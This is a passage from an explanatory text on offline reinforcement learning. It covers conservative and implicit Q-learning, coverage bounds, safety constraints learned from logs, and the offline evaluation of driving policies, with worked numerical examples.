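Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ].

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state and a′ is an action available there. The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less and sets an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps if γ = 0.99.

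The *Bellman update* starts from arbitrary guesses and repeatedly replaces the left-hand side with the right-hand side for every step in the log. With γ = 0.9, the right exit gets a value of 10 and the left exit 0. The next round gives the road from the depot to the roundabout a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, although the driver who took it earned nothing. A policy that always picks the action with the highest Q-value drives from the depot to the customer, whereas a clone of the two drivers would take the wrong exit half the time. Researchers call combining parts of different recorded trips in this way *stitching*.

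Stitching can work with very poor data. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) built a log for a small U-shaped maze from one perfect run and 99 runs of random moves. Their method, which repeats a form of the Bellman update, recovered values close to the correct ones and a much better policy than the one that produced the log. A simpler method estimated the value of the behaviour policy and improved on it only once. Its values fell too quickly with distance from the goal, and its policy was poor.

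### Why ordinary Q-learning fails on a fixed log

The weak point is the maximum in the Bellman update, which is taken over every action available in the next state, including actions that nobody took there. A neural network has to estimate the value of those actions without data on them. Suppose ten unrecorded actions are all worth 0, and the network's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is 0 on average, but the highest of the ten is 1.54 on average.

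Errors in a learned simulator can lead to a bad policy through the same selection effect. In Q-learning, the inflated value also enters the training target for the previous step, where taking another maximum inflates it further. If the true value is 0 everywhere and every state on a route has ten such actions with independent errors, the estimates settle at about 1.54/(1 − γ), which is 15.4 for γ = 0.9 and 154 for γ = 0.99.

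An agent that could act would try the overrated action, receive no reward and lower its estimate. An agent learning from a fixed log can't try the action, so its errors accumulate with each round of training, as Levine and colleagues explain. In their example, a standard algorithm trained on logs of a simulated running robot performed better at first, but its performance fell sharply as training continued. Larger logs did not generally prevent the fall, which suggests that it was not ordinary overfitting.

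A common precaution is to train several networks and use the lowest of their estimates. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues tried this on three logs from a simulated hopping robot in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The estimates were too high by 3.7 million to 26 trillion with two networks, and still too high by about 2,500 to 885,000 with 20.

### Staying close to the recorded behaviour

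One remedy is to limit how far the new policy may depart from the behaviour policy. Let β(a|s) be the probability that the behaviour policy took action a in state s. A designer can maximise the expected Q-value minus κ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(a|s)/β(a|s)) over the new policy's own choices. The best policy under this penalty is proportional to

β(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/κ).

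Suppose people took action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, and B is worth one point more. With κ = 1, the new policy takes B 23% of the time, and with κ = 0.25 it takes B 86% of the time. An action with β = 0 keeps zero probability however high its estimated value is, so the errors described above can't lead the policy to choose it.

The restriction can make the policy perform badly. If a task needs B at five steps in a row and one wrong choice ends the attempt, a policy that takes B 23% of the time succeeds less than once in a thousand runs. The problem is clearer with a log of uniformly random actions. The learner has evidence about every action, yet the penalty still pulls the policy back towards random behaviour. Levine and colleagues therefore favour a limit based on the *support* of the data, which keeps the policy within the set of actions that have a high probability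 in the data but lets it concentrate on the best few of them.

Many methods of this kind need an estimate of β, which is hard to get when a log mixes the habits of many people. They also restrict the policy without correcting errors in the Q-values. Kumar and colleagues tested BEAR, a method that approximates a support limit, on a log from an expert hopping robot. The best of a set of randomly chosen actions came to have a higher estimated Q-value than the expert's recorded actions. The gap grew as training continued, and the policy eventually got worse.

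### Lowering the value of unusual actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced, corrects the Q-values themselves. Let μ(a|s) be the probability of an action under a proposed policy, usually one that favours whatever currently looks best. Let y be the training target from the Bellman update. CQL chooses the Q-values that minimise

α · ( E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_β[Q(s, a)] ) + ½ · E_log[ (Q(s, a) − y)² ].

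The squared term is the usual training error. The bracketed term pushes down the values of proposed actions and pushes up the values of recorded ones, and α sets how strongly it does so.

The effect is easy to calculate when a table holds a separate number for each state and action. For one action in one state, the terms that contain its Q-value are

αμQ − αβQ + ½β(Q − y)².

The last term includes β because the log contains the action in that fraction of visits to the state. At the minimum the slope is zero, so α(μ − β) + β(Q − y) = 0, which gives

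Q = y − α(μ/β − 1).

CQL therefore lowers each value by α(μ/β − 1). Take two actions, one common in the log and one rare, and a proposed policy that picks each half the time:

| | Common action | Rare action |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded probability, β | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Proposed probability, μ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| μ/β − 1 | −0.44 | 4 |
| Change in Q-value | up by 0.44α | down by 4α |

With α = 0.1, the rare action now has to look at least 0.44 points better than the common one before the policy prefers it.

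CQL has raised the estimated value of the common action, so its basic guarantee is a cautious estimate of the policy's expected value, not of every Q-value. In the example, the proposed policy's value falls on average by (4α − 0.44α)/2, or about 1.78α. In general, it falls by α times the sum of (μ − β)²/β over the actions, which is never negative and is zero only if the policy matches the log. If μ is the policy under evaluation and α is large enough to outweigh sampling error, then with high probability the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value in every state in the log.

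Without the term that raises the Q-values of recorded actions, CQL would still give a lower bound on every Q-value, but a much more pessimistic one. On the three hopping-robot logs, that version underestimated the policy's value by 23 to 157 points, compared with 7 to 43 for standard CQL. Kumar and colleagues prove their bounds for Q-values stored in tables and for some simple function approximators, and leave rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

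This kind of caution also suppresses good actions that are rare in the data. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, mixed expert runs of two simulated robots with random ones, keeping each log at a million steps. CQL's performance fell as they raised the random share from 50% to 90%, although the 90% log still had 100,000 expert steps. The formula suggests why. If a policy always takes the expert's action (μ = 1), CQL lowers that action's value by α when it makes up half the records in a state and by 9α when it makes up a tenth.

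Zhang and colleagues respond by using a tighter lower bound on the policy's true value, and by grouping similar steps and training more often on the rare groups. The extra training may help in medicine, where they note that severe events are rare but important. It also puts more weight on the records with the least evidence behind them, so they add an extra penalty for unfamiliar actions near those records.

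### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, avoids the overestimation problem by never evaluating an unrecorded action during training. It still has to approximate the maximum in the Bellman update. A log of camera images seldom contains the same state twice, so IQL usually can't compare several recorded actions from one state and pick the best. Instead, it trains a second network, V(s), to predict an average, weighted toward the high end, of the Q-values of the actions people took in similar states.

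For each recorded step, let u = Q(s, a) − V(s). Training minimises u² multiplied by τ when V is too low and by 1 − τ when V is too high. With τ = 0.5, this gives the ordinary average. With τ = 0.9, the loss for an estimate that is too low is nine times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes V upwards. Statisticians call the result an *expectile*.

Suppose 90% of the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and 10% are worth 1. The expectile is 0.1 for τ = 0.5, 0.5 for τ = 0.9 and 0.92 for τ = 0.99. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that V approaches the value of the best recorded action as τ approaches 1. But a very high τ makes training harder and more sensitive to noise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ as the degree of optimism within the data and gives 0.7 as a compromise.

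IQL then trains Q(s, a) to match r(s, a) + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared error, which averages over outcomes. It takes the expectile only over the choice of action, when training V. This separation keeps lucky outcomes from inflating the values. Suppose a reckless way of overtaking saves time in one attempt out of ten and loses time in the rest. A high expectile over outcomes would value it as if the lucky attempt were typical, whereas IQL assigns it the true average value.

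The final step is behaviour cloning with each recorded action weighted by exp(λ(Q − V)). With λ = 0, this is plain cloning. With λ = 3, an action worth 1 in the example gets about 20 times the weight of an action worth 0, so the policy takes a good action 69% of the time, up from 10% in the log.

IQL keeps unrecorded actions out of its value estimates, but the finished policy can still choose an action that nobody took. Kostrikov and colleagues use a policy that outputs a bell curve centred on a single action. If half the drivers in a log steered left around a tree and half steered right, and both choices worked equally well, a curve fitted to their actions would be centred on steering straight into the tree. Avoiding this requires a policy that can represent two separate good choices.

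D4RL, a set of logs from 2020, includes large mazes that a simulated ant-like robot can solve only by combining parts of different runs. In 2021, IQL scored 40 and 48 out of 100 on two of these mazes, compared with 16 and 15 for CQL and 0 on both for cloning. These early scores support the idea of stitching but are too old to rank current systems.

### Counting the evidence

CQL's penalty depends on how large a share of the records an action has. A more direct form of pessimism depends on how many times people have tried it. Suppose a hospital scores recovery from 0 to 1. One treatment has an average score of 0.70 over 400 patients, and another has an average of 0.90 over 4 patients. The error of an average shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, so a cautious learner subtracts 1/√n:

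| Treatment | Patients, n | Average score | Penalty, 1/√n | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 400 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| New | 4 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The learner picks the established treatment. The new one may well be better, but four patients are too few to show it. If the new treatment's average stayed at 0.90, the learner would pick it once seventeen patients had received it.

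If both treatments had a hundred times as many patients and the same averages, the penalties would shrink to 0.005 and 0.05, and the new treatment would score higher, at 0.85 against 0.695. But CQL would apply the same penalty as before unless somebody lowered α, because each treatment's share of the records wouldn't have changed.

If every average is within its penalty of the true value, the treatment with the highest cautious score is worse than the best treatment by at most twice the *best* treatment's penalty, however badly the log covers the others. This is because the chosen treatment is at least as good as its cautious score, which is at least as high as the best treatment's cautious score. The best treatment's cautious score is, in turn, below its true value by at most twice its penalty. How often the averages fall within their penalties depends on the size of the penalty. For scores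 between 0 and 1, an average can miss by more than 1/√n up to 27% of the time under a standard bound. Doubling the penalty from 1/√n to 2/√n cuts this to less than one time in a thousand.

When the task involves a sequence of decisions, the learner subtracts this kind of penalty in every Bellman update, so the sequence's estimated value falls with each step that the data covers poorly.

### What must the log contain?

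In the hospital example, the guarantee depends only on how well the log covers the best option. *Single-policy coverage* extends this idea to whole runs. Let d*(s, a) be the fraction of time the best policy spends taking action a in state s, and let d_log(s, a) be the fraction of the log made up of that state and action. The coverage number C* is the largest value of d*(s, a)/d_log(s, a) over all states and actions.

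If the best policy produced the log, C* = 1. If the best policy spends 10% of its time on a mountain road that makes up 1% of the log, C* is at least 10. If it takes even one turning that nobody recorded, C* is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. The log doesn't have to cover what bad policies would do, although older theory often required this.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, analyse a method that subtracts count-based penalties, for tasks in which the total reward of a run is at most 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that its expected shortfall from the best policy is at most about

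√(C*·S·T/N) + C*·S·T/N,

where S is the number of states, T the effective horizon and N the number of recorded steps. With C* = 10, 1,000 states, a horizon of 100 and 100 million recorded steps, this comes to 0.11.

Their corresponding bound for cloning is (C* − 1)T/2 + S·T/N. The first term reflects the demonstrators' mistakes, and more data does not reduce it. In the same example this term is 450, which makes the bound uninformative because the shortfall can never exceed 1. If the best policy produced the data, the first term is zero and cloning's bound is 0.001, compared with about 0.03 for the pessimistic method.

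These formulas treat every state separately, which doesn't work for a car with cameras because almost every image is new. A practical learner has to generalise from one state to another. For cloning, the log-loss theorem of Foster and colleagues allows this, because its bound depends on the number of candidate policies and not on the number of states. Offline reinforcement learning is harder in this respect. In 2021, Dylan Foster and three other researchers proved that the data needed can still grow with the number of states, even if the log covers every policy well and the learner's candidates include the correct Q-values. A guarantee for large problems therefore needs stronger assumptions about the log or the candidate Q-values, and a designer can seldom check either.

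### When is it better than cloning?

Kumar and colleagues prove that if the log comes from a perfect demonstrator and the task has no helpful structure, no method, including offline reinforcement learning, can improve on cloning in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. Both cloning and offline reinforcement learning fail in states missing from the log, and rewards recorded in other states don't show what to do there.

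The advantage appears when most states offer many actions that are nearly as good as the best one. Kumar and colleagues call a state *critical* if it offers only a few. A robot crossing an open room can head for a doorway in many ways, but it must steer precisely to get through. Cloning tries to copy the demonstrator's exact path across the room, while a learner with rewards can discover that many paths are good enough. Kumar and colleagues prove that one offline method does at least about as well as cloning if a run contains only about one critical state on average and the log covers the relevant states and actions well.

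On a cliff path, where one wrong step at any point is fatal, every state is critical, so this argument shows no advantage for learning from rewards. The theory favours learning from rewards most clearly where mistakes do little harm.

Imperfect data can even be better than expert data, for much the same reason that disturbed demonstrations help cloning. A noisy demonstrator strays from the usual path and sometimes returns, and the rewards show which responses worked. Kumar and colleagues tested this by comparing success rates on simulated robot-arm tasks, giving each method the same amount of data.

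| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33% | 23% | 52% | 92% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 15% | 12% | 24% | 86% |

The gain from noisy data is large, but the noisy logs include failed attempts, which are easy to collect with a simulated arm and unacceptable with a car. CQL also wasn't better on every task. Cloning did better at opening a door with a simulated hand, by 86% to 79%, and in a large maze with expert data, where CQL never reached the goal.

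The two middle columns show how much the results depend on tuning. Without it, CQL did worse than cloning on two of the three tasks. Kumar and colleagues adjusted the network by watching how the Q-values behaved in training, and needed no further trials. IQL is also sensitive to its settings. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) varied one implementation choice at a time and found five changes that each cut IQL's total score by 14% to 17%, including a different learning rate, too high a value of τ and unscaled rewards. An engineer who has only the log can't run the robot to detect such a drop, and must find another way to choose the settings.

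Recent results favour combining cloning with rewards. Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent that learned from a fixed log, practised in a learned model while staying close to its cloned policy. It got further than a policy cloned from the same recordings. The 2026 robot fleet trained on its own successful runs, which resembles IQL's weighted cloning without the Q-values. But the fleet kept producing new runs, so its results don't show that a fixed log would have been enough.

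In a similar case, an older robot-grasping system learned effective grasps from about 500,000 logged attempts, but Levine and colleagues report that further practice on the robot improved it considerably. In medicine, where practising on patients is ruled out, they describe even using a fully trained policy as a difficult prospect for clinicians.

### Why a cautious value estimate does not make a policy safe

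Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL gives a "safe policy improvement", meaning that, with high probability, the new policy's expected total reward is no more than a stated margin below the behaviour policy's. The margin grows when the log has few records of the states the new policy would visit in a model built from the log. This is useful protection against a worse average, but it doesn't limit rare disasters. For example, replacing the hypothetical corner-cutting car with the swerving one, which has a lower expected cost but occasionally hits a tree, would count as a safe improvement.

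The value estimates also hold only for states in the log. Q-learning computes every update from recorded states, so during training it evaluates unfamiliar actions but no unfamiliar states. In use, the policy can drift into new states, as a cloned policy can, and CQL's guarantee does not cover the Q-values there.

A larger problem is that pessimism penalises actions with few records, but people often do dangerous things many times without harm. Suppose 400 logged drivers overtook on a blind bend and another 400 waited behind the lorry. If overtaking ends in a crash once in a thousand attempts, the log has a 67% chance of containing no crashes. Suppose also that each overtaking without a crash scores 0.90 and each wait scores 0.70. The count-based penalty is 0.05 for both, since each has 400 records, so overtaking still scores higher, at 0.85 to 0.65.

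More data would not change the decision. If a crash scores 0, the true average for overtaking is 0.899, which is still above 0.70. The learner would estimate the expected reward correctly and still overtake on every blind bend. To prevent this, somebody has to make the penalty for a crash far larger or set a separate limit on how often crashes may happen.

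## Can safety limits be learned from logs with few or no accidents?

A separate limit on crashes can stop a learner from overtaking on every blind bend, and nobody then has to decide how much saved time is worth one crash. But the learner has to work out from the log which actions would break the limit, and logs from careful operators contain few examples of such actions.

### A limit on the average

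Let J_r(π) be a policy's expected total reward and J_c(π) its expected total cost. *Constrained reinforcement learning* looks for the policy that

maximises J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ κ,

where κ is the limit. When the learner has only a log, the policy must also stay close to the recorded behaviour, as Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) state the problem in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*.

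A common method gives each unit of cost a weight λ, called a *multiplier*. The learner chooses the policy π that maximises J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − κ). It raises λ while the estimated cost is above the limit κ and lowers λ, but never below zero, while the estimated cost is under the limit.

In the blind-bend example, overtaking gains 0.199 points on average compared with waiting and adds 0.001 crashes, so it is worthwhile at any λ below 199. Suppose the limit is one crash in 10,000 bends. The best policy always overtakes when λ is below 199, which causes ten times as many crashes as the limit allows, and always waits when λ is above 199. Neither matches the best policy within the limit, which overtakes on one bend in ten, so λ can keep swinging past the right value. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) traces the instability of such methods to the fact that the cost estimate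 and the policy depend on each other.

The learner estimates cost from the log with the same Bellman update as reward:

Q_c(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ · E[ Q_c(s′, a′) ],

where a′ is the policy's next action. The two kinds of error have very different consequences. If the estimate is too high, the car waits behind a lorry for no reason. If it is too low, the car may crash. Training also tends to find the low estimates, because an action with high reward and an underestimated cost looks like a bargain. Keswani and colleagues guard against this by training two networks for each quantity and using the higher estimate of danger and the lower estimate of reward.

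Using two networks does not help if none of the 400 recorded overtakings includes a crash. The estimated cost is then zero, λ falls to zero and the policy overtakes on every bend. A more cautious method could use an upper bound on the crash rate, which for 400 crash-free records is about 0.75% at 95% confidence. But 400 crash-free records of waiting would give the same bound, so it could not show which action is safer. Showing that either action leads to at most one crash in 10,000 would take about 30,000 crash-free records of that action.

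### A limit at every state

If a safety limit applies only to the average across runs, one run can go badly if enough others go well. A stricter limit applies at every step, so an agent must avoid both violations and any state from which a violation is inevitable.

Suppose a car is heading for a wall on a road marked out in cells. At each step it can change its speed by one, and then it moves as many cells as its new speed. At speed 4 with six clear cells ahead, it can brake and move 3, 2, 1 and 0 cells, stopping just short of the wall. With five clear cells, the same braking takes it into the wall on the third step. The car hasn't hit anything yet in either case, but only the state with six clear cells is *feasible*, meaning that some policy can avoid every future violation from there.

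*Reachability analysis* works out which states are feasible. Give each state a number h(s), which Keswani and colleagues set to −1 if the state is safe and 25 if it is a violation. The hazard value V_h(s) is the largest h the agent will meet from s onwards if it acts as safely as possible. A state is feasible if V_h(s) ≤ 0. When each action has a single outcome, the values satisfy

V_h(s) = max( h(s), min over a of V_h(s′) ).

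The calculation runs backwards from the wall. With no cells left and speed 2, every action hits the wall, so that state gets 25. That value passes back to the state with two cells left and speed 3, and then to the one with five cells left and speed 4. Reward passes back through a log in a similar way, but it adds up over a run, while the hazard value takes the maximum, so later good behaviour can't make up for a crash.

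FOCAL, the method of Keswani and colleagues, uses IQL's expectile in reverse to estimate the lowest hazard among recorded actions, because taking the minimum over all actions would favour unrecorded ones whose hazard the network underestimates. FOCAL then trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions with small changes towards more reward in feasible states and less hazard in infeasible ones. In use, the policy generates 16 actions. FOCAL discards those it predicts to be unsafe and takes the most rewarding of the rest, or the least hazardous action if none are left.

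### How often do current methods keep the limit?

DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) is a standard benchmark of 38 tasks with simulated robots and cars. Its logs record rewards and costs and include many unsafe runs. A policy counts as safe if its average cost per run is within the limit. Keswani and colleagues compared methods on 26 of the tasks, with cost limits of 5 or 10 per run.

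| Method | How it treats cost | Tasks within the limit, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Ignores it | 0 |
| BCQ-Lag | Multiplier | 1 |
| CPQ | Penalty for unsafe or unfamiliar actions | 12 |
| FISOR | Reachability | 26 |
| FOCAL | Reachability | 26 |

CPQ's 12 tasks include all nine driving tasks, but on those it earned less reward than the worst run in the log, rather like the hypothetical car that crawls everywhere. On average, FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR, an earlier reachability method, on the robot tasks and about the same on the driving tasks.

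Reachability clearly did better than a multiplier here, but "within the limit" is a lenient standard because the benchmark checks only the average cost, while FOCAL is designed to prevent violations at every state. On one driving task, FOCAL's average cost was 94% of the limit, or 4.7 units per drive, in a simulator where the car is supposed to avoid collisions and stay on the road. Keswani and colleagues also found that, on three robot tasks, the software had classified the chosen action as safe at between 12.5% and 25.7% of the steps that came before a violation.

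#### Keeping track of a budget

Brahmanage and Kumar apply reachability to a limit on total cost. They first estimate Q_min(s, a), ignoring reward. This is the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then keeping further cost as low as possible. In use, the agent tracks its remaining budget δ and is meant to take only actions with Q_min(s, a) ≤ δ. For example, a car that may spend ten steps outside its lane and has already spent seven can't begin a manoeuvre that needs at least four more. The method needs no multiplier because Q_min doesn't depend on the policy being trained.

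Chance makes the bookkeeping harder, because a gust of wind may leave the car where even the most careful driving would cost more than the remaining budget. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore set the new budget to

δ′ = V_min(s′) + (δ − Q_min(s, a)) / γ,

which is the lowest expected cost from the new state plus whatever the agent had to spare. Since Q_min(s, a) = c + γ · E[V_min(s′)], the average of γδ′ is δ − c. On average, then, the budget falls by exactly the cost paid, and with exact estimates the expected total stays within the limit. An unlucky run simply gets a larger budget, so the guarantee does not cover each run.

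The average cost was within the limit on all 28 DSRL tasks in Brahmanage and Kumar's main results. In one button-pressing task, however, it was 0.79 of the limit with a spread of 2.10. Cost can't be negative, so a spread that wide means that some evaluations had costs several times the limit.

In another test, using ship-tracking records from the Singapore Strait, the method had a success rate of 88% and a close-encounter rate of 0.26, compared with 0.30 for the recorded ships. A rival method had a close-encounter rate of only 0.11 but never succeeded.

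#### Filtering a cloned policy

*V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) leaves the cloned policy as it is and corrects its actions. It learns a *barrier function* from a log and a definition of the unsafe states. The function is positive where the agent can stay safe and negative where it can't. At each step, the software picks the action closest to the clone's that keeps the barrier value from falling too fast. The permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe region.

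In simulations of a vehicle avoiding a fixed obstacle, the clone alone was safe in 48.9% of runs. Adding the filter, learned from the same log, raised this to 98.3%, compared with 95.8% for FISOR. The filter needs a model of how the vehicle responds to its controls, which is also learned from the log. With the true model, 99.5% of runs were safe. Tayal and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the agent safe if the barrier and the model are exact, but acknowledge that a learned barrier is not a verified certificate.

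### Logs without violations

All these methods learned from logs or labels that showed what a violation was. Keswani and colleagues examined three DSRL tasks in which robots must stay below a speed limit, and found that fewer than 3% of recorded runs were free of violations. To simulate data from a more careful operator, they retrained FOCAL on the 20% of runs with the lowest cost. It stayed within the limit on all three tasks, but its reward fell from 0.83 to 0.27 for a hopping robot and from 0.81 to 0.46 for an ant-like one. Even the selected runs had an average cost of between 10 and 19, so the test did not show how FOCAL performs when the logs contain no violations.

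If the log contains no violations, h(s) is −1 everywhere and the calculation classifies every recorded state as feasible. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*. Their example is a robot that people stop whenever it is about to hit something. The last recorded state is safe, but the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle if nobody had stopped it. A method that treats all the data as equally safe will learn nothing from these interventions.

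Their method, PROCO, gets the missing information from a written description of the safety rule. A language model turns the description into a cost function, with instructions to make it stricter than the rule. PROCO then tests the function on the log. The function must flag every known violation (Xue and colleagues allow for zero to 100), and the share of safe states it flags must fall within a set range. If the function fails, the language model receives the results and writes a new version.

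PROCO also trains several models of the robot's dynamics on the log. It runs the current policy in these models, starting from recorded states and adding some noise to the policy's actions, and keeps the simulated runs in which the cost function flags a violation. The reachability calculation can then work backward from these violations. When the models predict different next states, PROCO uses the most dangerous one.

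The stricter rule shortens the simulations. In the wall example, suppose the cost function also flags any state with no clear cells left. The car at speed 4 with five clear cells, which cannot avoid crashing, now reaches a flagged state after two steps instead of three, so the models have fewer steps in which to make errors. But the car with six clear cells also ends up in a flagged state, although it would have stopped in time.

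Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with logs that contain only safe behaviour. They report that adding it to several existing methods reduced violations and improved safety by over 400%. This seems a sensible way to use knowledge that people can put into words. But the cost function can flag a danger only if somebody described it and the recorded state includes it. The dynamics models also have to predict what happens outside the data, where they can all be wrong in the same way, as with black ice.

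### Many limits fit the same demonstrations

If nobody can write the rule down, a learner might infer it from what careful people avoid. Avoiding something is informative only if doing it would have benefited the demonstrator. Suppose drivers could reach a depot sooner by crossing three patches of ground, A, B and C, but all take a longer road around them. Assuming the drivers wanted to save time, the learner can infer that at least one patch is off limits.

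When drivers detour around three patches of ground that a shorter route would cross, the learner can't tell which patches are forbidden. It could be any one of them, any two or all three, and each of these seven possibilities explains the detour equally well. Patches that would not have saved any driver time could also be forbidden or not, and 20 such patches multiply the number of possible limits by about a million. More recordings of the same detour would not rule out any of these possibilities. The learner may also be wrong about what the drivers wanted, for instance if they were avoiding a toll.

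Several sets of limits can fit the same logs, so the learner needs a rule for choosing among them. Choosing the set with the fewest prohibitions leaves the most freedom but may still allow entering a ditch. Forbidding everything that nobody did in the logs keeps the learner out of the ditch but also rules out many harmless actions.

Tayal and colleagues review three methods for learning a barrier from demonstrations. One fits the barrier only to expert runs, another filters out states and actions that are unlikely under a cloned policy, and the third penalises optimistic predictions about unfamiliar states. They object that such methods stay close to the demonstrations and underestimate the size of the safe region. In the vehicle test, filters of these three kinds kept 92.5% to 93.6% of runs safe, far more than the clone alone but less than the 98.3% for V-OCBF, which was given the set of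 unsafe states.

### Safe behaviour from the wrong rewards

Forbidding everything outside the data can work surprisingly well, even when nobody intended it. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained standard offline methods on logs after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. One log came from a simulated hopping robot of moderate skill. A run lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends early if the robot falls. The table shows scores, based on the true reward, for ATAC, a strongly pessimistic method.

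| Policy | Average steps per run | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded behaviour | 457 | 44 |
| Behaviour cloning | 541 | 53 |
| ATAC, true rewards | 808 | 85 |
| ATAC, all rewards zero | 1,000 | 94 |
| ATAC, random rewards | 999 | 92 |
| ATAC, reversed rewards | 998 | 92 |

With reversed rewards, a learner loses points for each step it stays upright, so one practising in the simulator could lose fewer points by falling over. The offline learner stayed upright almost to the end of every run.

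Li and colleagues explain that pessimism acts as a hidden safety limit. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Staying in the data forever is worth at least −100, even if every step scores −1. If the learner values everything outside the data at −200, leaving at once is always worse than staying, whatever the recorded rewards. Li and colleagues prove that sufficiently pessimistic methods approximately solve a constrained problem in which each step outside the support of the data has a cost of 1 and the limit on cost is zero. They call this tendency to stay within the data a *survival instinct*.

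Their grid-world example shows how staying within the data can lead an agent to a goal. The agent has to reach a key and avoid lava. Recorded runs that touch the lava stop there, and other runs continue until time is up. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. The learner uses a count-based penalty and assumes the worst about whatever follows a run that was cut short. It learns the same policy with zero, random or reversed rewards: it goes to the key, where it can remain in the data longest. Behaviour cloning fails because it copies actions that are in the data but lead to places where the recordings stop.

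A recording that stops early is therefore informative even without a cost label. If people halt a robot just before a collision, the recording misleads a method that treats every recorded state as safe, but it gives a pessimistic learner a reason to avoid where the recording ends. This effect depends on how the log represents the ending. Before training on the wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the steps in which the hopping robot fell. If the data had included a fall as a permanent state, the robot could have stayed within the data by falling.

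#### When it works and when it fails

The result requires that the method be pessimistic enough and that any policy able to stay within the data for a long time also do well by the true reward. For safety alone, it is enough that the data contain only safe states and that some policy can stay within them. A sufficiently pessimistic learner then has a high probability of visiting only safe states.

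CQL often failed on the first condition. On a log from a simulated two-legged walker, its runs lasted 991 steps with the true rewards but 87 to 322 steps with the wrong ones.

The data were unfavourable for HalfCheetah, a running robot, because every run lasts 1,000 steps however badly the robot moves. Staying within the data therefore gives little guidance on how to run well, and methods trained on the wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour. More varied data can also weaken the effect by offering more ways to survive. On a mixed log from the hopping robot, ATAC trained on the wrong rewards still kept the robot upright for over 900 steps on average, but the robot hopped less well, scoring between 48 and 77 compared with 101 under the true rewards.

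Li and colleagues chose each method's degree of pessimism by testing up to four settings in the simulator and keeping the one whose policy had the best true score. An operator who can't test policies on the road can't choose the setting this way.

Li and colleagues tested safety more directly on 16 Safety-Gymnasium logs. They deleted every step with a safety cost, kept the true rewards and trained ordinary offline methods on the rest. One of these methods, ATAC, stayed within the cost limit on 9 of the 16 tasks. The best specialised method for each task, trained on the full log with its costs, stayed within the limit on 7. But on tasks where a robot moves in a circle, ATAC's cost was between 2.8 and 6 times the limit, worse than the specialised methods. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary.

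A log with its violations deleted also differs from one that never had any. Someone had to label the unsafe steps first, and the remaining data still include the moments just before them, which show where the danger begins. A careful operator's log may contain nothing close to that point, so limits learned from it would be safer but leave the agent less room to act.

Restricting a learner to behaviour found in the data would not settle whether overtaking on the blind bend is safe. If none of the recorded drivers crashed, the learner could not discover the danger from their drives. Someone who knows why the bend is dangerous could delete the overtaking from the log or write a rule against it.

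## How can a policy be judged before it is allowed to act?

A rule against overtaking on blind bends removes one danger, but someone still has to decide whether the finished policy is fit to drive. Letting it drive would answer that question, but could cause the accident the test is meant to prevent. A safer test is to measure how closely the policy predicts the human's actions in recordings kept out of its training. Of three policies compared, comma.ai's recordings-only policy did best on this test but worst when it had to steer, and larger comparisons suggest that this was not a coincidence.

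### Low error on recordings, poor driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer in a driving simulator. They compared each network's steering error on recordings with the share of trips it completed in a town that was not in its training data. Among the half of the networks with the lowest errors, the correlation between squared error and trip completion had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

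Two of the networks had similar errors on the recordings, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A brief mistake at a junction barely changes an error averaged over thousands of steps.

When Codevilla and colleagues added views from two side-facing cameras to the test data, the correlation rose to 0.77, presumably because those views resemble what a car sees after it has strayed. They also tried a score that counts how often the error exceeds a tenth of the human's steering angle. This score picked out the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons, while squared error did so in 6.

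In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) used longer simulated routes through more varied towns than earlier studies had, and found even weaker correlations between a network's errors on recorded data and its driving performance. Giving more weight to errors where the network was uncertain improved the correlation by over 13%.

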